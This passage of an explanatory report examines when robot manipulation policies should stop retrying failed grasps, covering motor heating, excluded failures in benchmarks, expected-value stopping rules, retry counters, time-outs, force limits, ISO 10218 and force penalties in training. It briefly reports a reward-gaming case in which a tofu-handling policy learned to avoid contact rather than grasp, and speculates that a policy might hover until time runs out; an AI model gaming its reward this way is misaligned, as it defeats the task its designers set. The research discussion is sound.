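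Heat can in turn cause failures. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), an SO-101 arm lifted a cube in 20 of 20 trials with cool motors, 15 of 20 with a hot shoulder motor, and 14 of 20 with the shoulder and wrist motors both hot. These drops are probably not due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.05 and 0.02). Running the arm under load had heated the motors, and a long series of retries might do the same. Early retries could then make later ones less likely to succeed, though the experiment didn't test this.

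Damage is easy to overlook in published success rates. *AutoEval* re-runs trials with motor failures and excludes the originals from its scores. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes runs in which the robot pushed hard enough to tear fixtures loose. These exclusions may be reasonable for comparing policies, but they remove the cases most relevant to damage. *SPIN* (2025) counts such failures. Its policy succeeded in 51 of 60 real trials, and impacts that exceeded the arm's torque limits were among the main causes of failure.

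Robot accidents that reach the news tend not to come from retrying. For example, Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that a humanoid lost part of a leg after a failed side flip. Repeated attempts could plausibly crush boxes or spill drinks, but no incident here is a documented case of damage from retrying.

### When another attempt is worth making

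In the earlier example, the robot's strategy never works in 30% of scenes, so its chance of success falls from 60% on the first attempt to about 21% after one failure and 4% after two. If success earns 10 points and each failed attempt loses c points, an attempt with a chance p of success earns 10p − c(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only if p is greater than c/(10 + c), which is 1/11, or about 9.1%, when c = 1.

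| Attempt | Chance of success | Average value if a failure costs 0.1 | If it costs 1 | If it costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | +5.96 | +5.60 | +4.80 |
| Second, after one failure | 21.4% | +2.07 | +1.36 | −0.21 |
| Third, after two failures | 3.9% | +0.29 | −0.57 | −2.49 |
| Fourth, after three failures | 0.6% | −0.04 | −0.94 | −2.92 |

When the penalty for a failure is 1, only one retry is worthwhile. The chance of success keeps falling, so no later attempt can make up for the expected loss from a second retry. With a fragile object, for which the penalty might be 3, the robot should stop after its first failed attempt. If the penalty is close to zero, two retries are worthwhile.

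The rule depends on how quickly the chance of success falls, and in some systems it may not fall at all. In five later sessions, Telrandhe and Sharma's arm put the cube into the tray in 28 of 47 attempts (60%). Of the 13 attempts that directly followed a failure, 8 succeeded (62%, 95% Wilson interval 36–82%). The chance may have held steady because a failure often left the cube in a new place, while the arm returned to its usual starting pose. If the chance stays at 60%, every retry is worth as much as the first attempt, and a robot following the rule would keep retrying until it succeeded.

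Whether a retry is worth making also depends on the cause of the failure. If a retry needs a 9.1% chance of success to be worth making, the weakest model in *RoboARCade* would roughly break even after a near miss (9% success) and should stop after a wrong approach (2%). The best model's retries succeeded often enough to be worth making in both cases.

A robot does not always have to choose between repeating a failed action and stopping. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated robot that has to find an apple. Its VLA policy repeated failed forward moves, built up a safety cost of 23 and never arrived. A cautious method that checked only the next move ended the episode early, at a cost of 3. Their method, which favours moves that leave a way to finish the task, reached the apple at a cost of 11. They chose this episode as an illustration,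 but across six test settings the method lowered the average safety cost by 1.9–57.5% and kept the success rate within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's.

A memoryless policy can't apply the stopping rule, because it can't count its failures. It could stop at random, but if the scene after a miss looks like the start of the task, it would sometimes stop before its first attempt. In practice, a component outside the network usually has to count the failures.

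### Attempt counters and time-outs

Telrandhe and Sharma tested a counter that called a person after two failures in a row. They ran two sessions with it and three without, for a total of 51 minutes of robot time.

| Measure | No limit | Limit of two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 37 of 47 (79%) | 21 of 32 (66%) |
| Share of execution time spent on failures | 27% | 36% |
| Successes per robot minute | 1.20 | 1.05 |
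| Human time per success | 2.3 s | 10.4 s |

The difference in success rate could easily be chance (p = 0.21), but there is no sign that the counter saved robot time. Sessions without it never had more than two failures in a row, so it had little to prevent. Of the 10.4 extra seconds of human time, 7.1 came from cubes that the robot knocked out of reach and only 0.8 from needless stops by the counter.

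This comparison provides little evidence about rare, long loops, which are the main reason to have a counter. Before these sessions, Telrandhe and Sharma had retrained the policy that got stuck above the cube, adding 25 demonstrations that started from failures. The retrained policy succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts, so the original loop had little chance to recur.

A retry counter depends on accurate failure detection. An early version of Telrandhe and Sharma's detector could mistake a cube in the air for one in the tray, and this false success would reset the count. They fixed the error by requiring the cube to stay almost still for 15 frames. *Body and Soul* (2026) describes a stricter system that counts verified physical failures at one stage of a task and keeps the count when the instruction changes. After two failures, such as two missed grasps, a vision-language model may take control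 for a limited time. It may take over sooner if the robot drops an object or moves unsafely.

Engineers can also check for repetition directly. The system in *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) ends a trial if its planning model repeats the same output after one retry, and allows at most 11 calls to the model. A check for identical outputs would miss repeated reaches by a VLA policy if random noise made them differ by a few millimetres.

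If an arm keeps pressing against a wall, a retry counter stays at zero because the first attempt never finishes, but a time-out can end the attempt. Telrandhe and Sharma capped each attempt at about 48 seconds. Only 7 of the 19 failures to put the cube in the tray came close to the cap, and another 11 ended sooner than a typical success. A time-out therefore limits the longest failures but doesn't prevent quick ones, such as knocking over a cup.

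A stall timer reacts faster. In *Emergent Dexterity*, software opened the gripper for one second whenever the joints had barely moved for two seconds. Opening the gripper can free an arm after a failed grasp, but the timer doesn't detect an arm that keeps repeating the same motions. In other tasks, the timer could also make the robot drop something it was deliberately holding still.

Slow wear can occur without exceeding any of these limits. *ROBOGATE* (2026) proposes monitoring the success rate over the last 100 cycles, with a warning after a 5% decline and a critical alarm after 10%. This monitoring could reveal a worn gripper or an overheating motor. But a robot that normally succeeds 90% of the time has a 7% chance of 85 or fewer successes in any given 100 cycles, so some warnings would be false.

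### Force limits and protective stops

A force limit can prevent damage even on the first attempt. A controller can limit force by capping the distance to the target, as Cufino and colleagues do, or by moving the target back until the calculated force is acceptable, as in *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026). Limiting the motors' current has a similar effect, because a motor's torque depends on its current.

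The right force limit depends on the task. The stiffest nut needed about 63 N, which would destroy a block of tofu. The direction of the force also matters. Cufino and colleagues' method stiffens the arm only along the groove, and the sideways force never exceeded 21 N. When they stiffened the whole arm instead, it reached 107 N in one trial. An arm can also push just below its limit for hours, heating its motors and wearing down whatever it touches.

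ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, with separate clauses for emergency stops, normal stops, protective stops, and power and force limiting. A protective stop halts the robot automatically when a safety function detects a hazard, such as a person coming too close. The latest edition (ISO, 2025) adds a test of the maximum force for one class of robots. The European standards organisation CEN requires its national members to withdraw conflicting standards by March 2027.

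Part 2 covers the finished installation and has an annex on limits for brief impacts and for sustained contact, in which a robot presses on part of the body. IBF Solutions explains that pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and force limits for large contact areas. These limits protect people, and a force that is safe for a person's arm can still crush a cardboard box. No clause title in Part 1 refers to repeated failed attempts, so a robot could presumably comply and still repeat the same failed grasp indefinitely.

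The standard also leaves out many of the places where companies want to use VLA policies. ISO restricts it to workplaces for adult workers and excludes household products and service robots that the public can reach, so it doesn't cover a robot folding laundry in a home. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

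Stopping can also do harm if the robot drops its load. According to IBF Solutions, the new edition calls for normal stops to be carried out safely, for example without accidentally releasing the load.

### Handing over to a person

A person can put a displaced object back, which none of the limits above can do, but this takes the person's time. Telrandhe and Sharma replayed their logs with a rule under which the robot calls for help only when a reset would improve the next attempt enough to justify the interruption. A reset took a person 8.8 seconds, and a success took about 50 seconds of robot time. If the person's time is as valuable as the robot's, a reset is worthwhile when it raises the chance of success by at least about 17 percentage points. The estimated gain was negative at all ten points where the rule could have triggered a call, so it never did. They haven't yet tested the rule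 on the running robot.

Engineers may also want to stop a robot from giving up too soon. *Learning from Physical Experience* (2026) gives the AI model controlling a robot written instructions not to give up because of one missed grasp or the effort already spent. The model must keep making "meaningfully changed" attempts while a safe and feasible strategy remains within its call budget. Requiring changes discourages plain repetition, but apart from the call budget, the approach relies on the model to judge which strategies are still safe.

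Handing over also requires somebody to be available. A robot that works alone at night needs a safe way to wait, such as putting the object down and moving its arm away.

### Force and damage in the training reward

Unlike RECAP, several recent training methods have a reward that directly penalises force or damage.

Ikemura, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects with Stress-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot in simulation to pick up and push tofu. The simulator calculates the stress at many points inside the tofu, and the penalty is proportional to

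−(0.8 s_top + 0.2 s_mean)² / 6000

where s_top is the median stress among the most stressed tenth of the points and s_mean is the average over all of them. A hard pinch at one corner therefore gets a large penalty even if the average stress is low. Overall, the method reduced stress by 36.5% compared with ordinary RL.

With the penalty alone, the robot learned to avoid the tofu and never picked it up, because the easiest way to cause no stress was to make no contact. With 20 demonstrations added, it succeeded 97% of the time.

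Ikemura and colleagues also tested the policies on a real arm, which lifted a wet piece of foam ten times with each policy. The policy from ordinary RL squeezed out 42% of the water, and the one trained with the penalty and demonstrations squeezed out 10%. Both succeeded every time, so their success rates alone would not have shown this difference. In simulation, the researchers left failed episodes out of the stress averages, so those results don't show how much harm the failed attempts did.

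Other rewards penalise particular kinds of contact. *Learning Reflexive Behavior* has a penalty that grows with the force above a threshold. *Ego2Real* (2026) trains two robot hands and penalises force on any part of a hand that shouldn't be touching the object yet, with a larger penalty for a collision than for a light graze. *ForceRFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives force readings to a small network that corrects a VLA policy's movements and learns from human supervision and task outcomes. It succeeded more often than policies trained by imitation at inserting plugs, fitting rings onto pegs and wiping a whiteboard. Force readings let a robot respond to contact, but they don't by themselves reward it for being gentle.

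A force penalty wouldn't necessarily teach a robot to stop retrying either. If a policy can't end the attempt and is unlikely to succeed, the highest-scoring behaviour may be to hover beside the object until time runs out, as the tofu policy avoided contact. The QT-Opt policy could end its own attempts, so a force penalty could teach it to stop sooner when its attempts are rough. Researchers could test this by training such a policy with and without the penalty and measuring the total force over all attempts, including those in failed runs.
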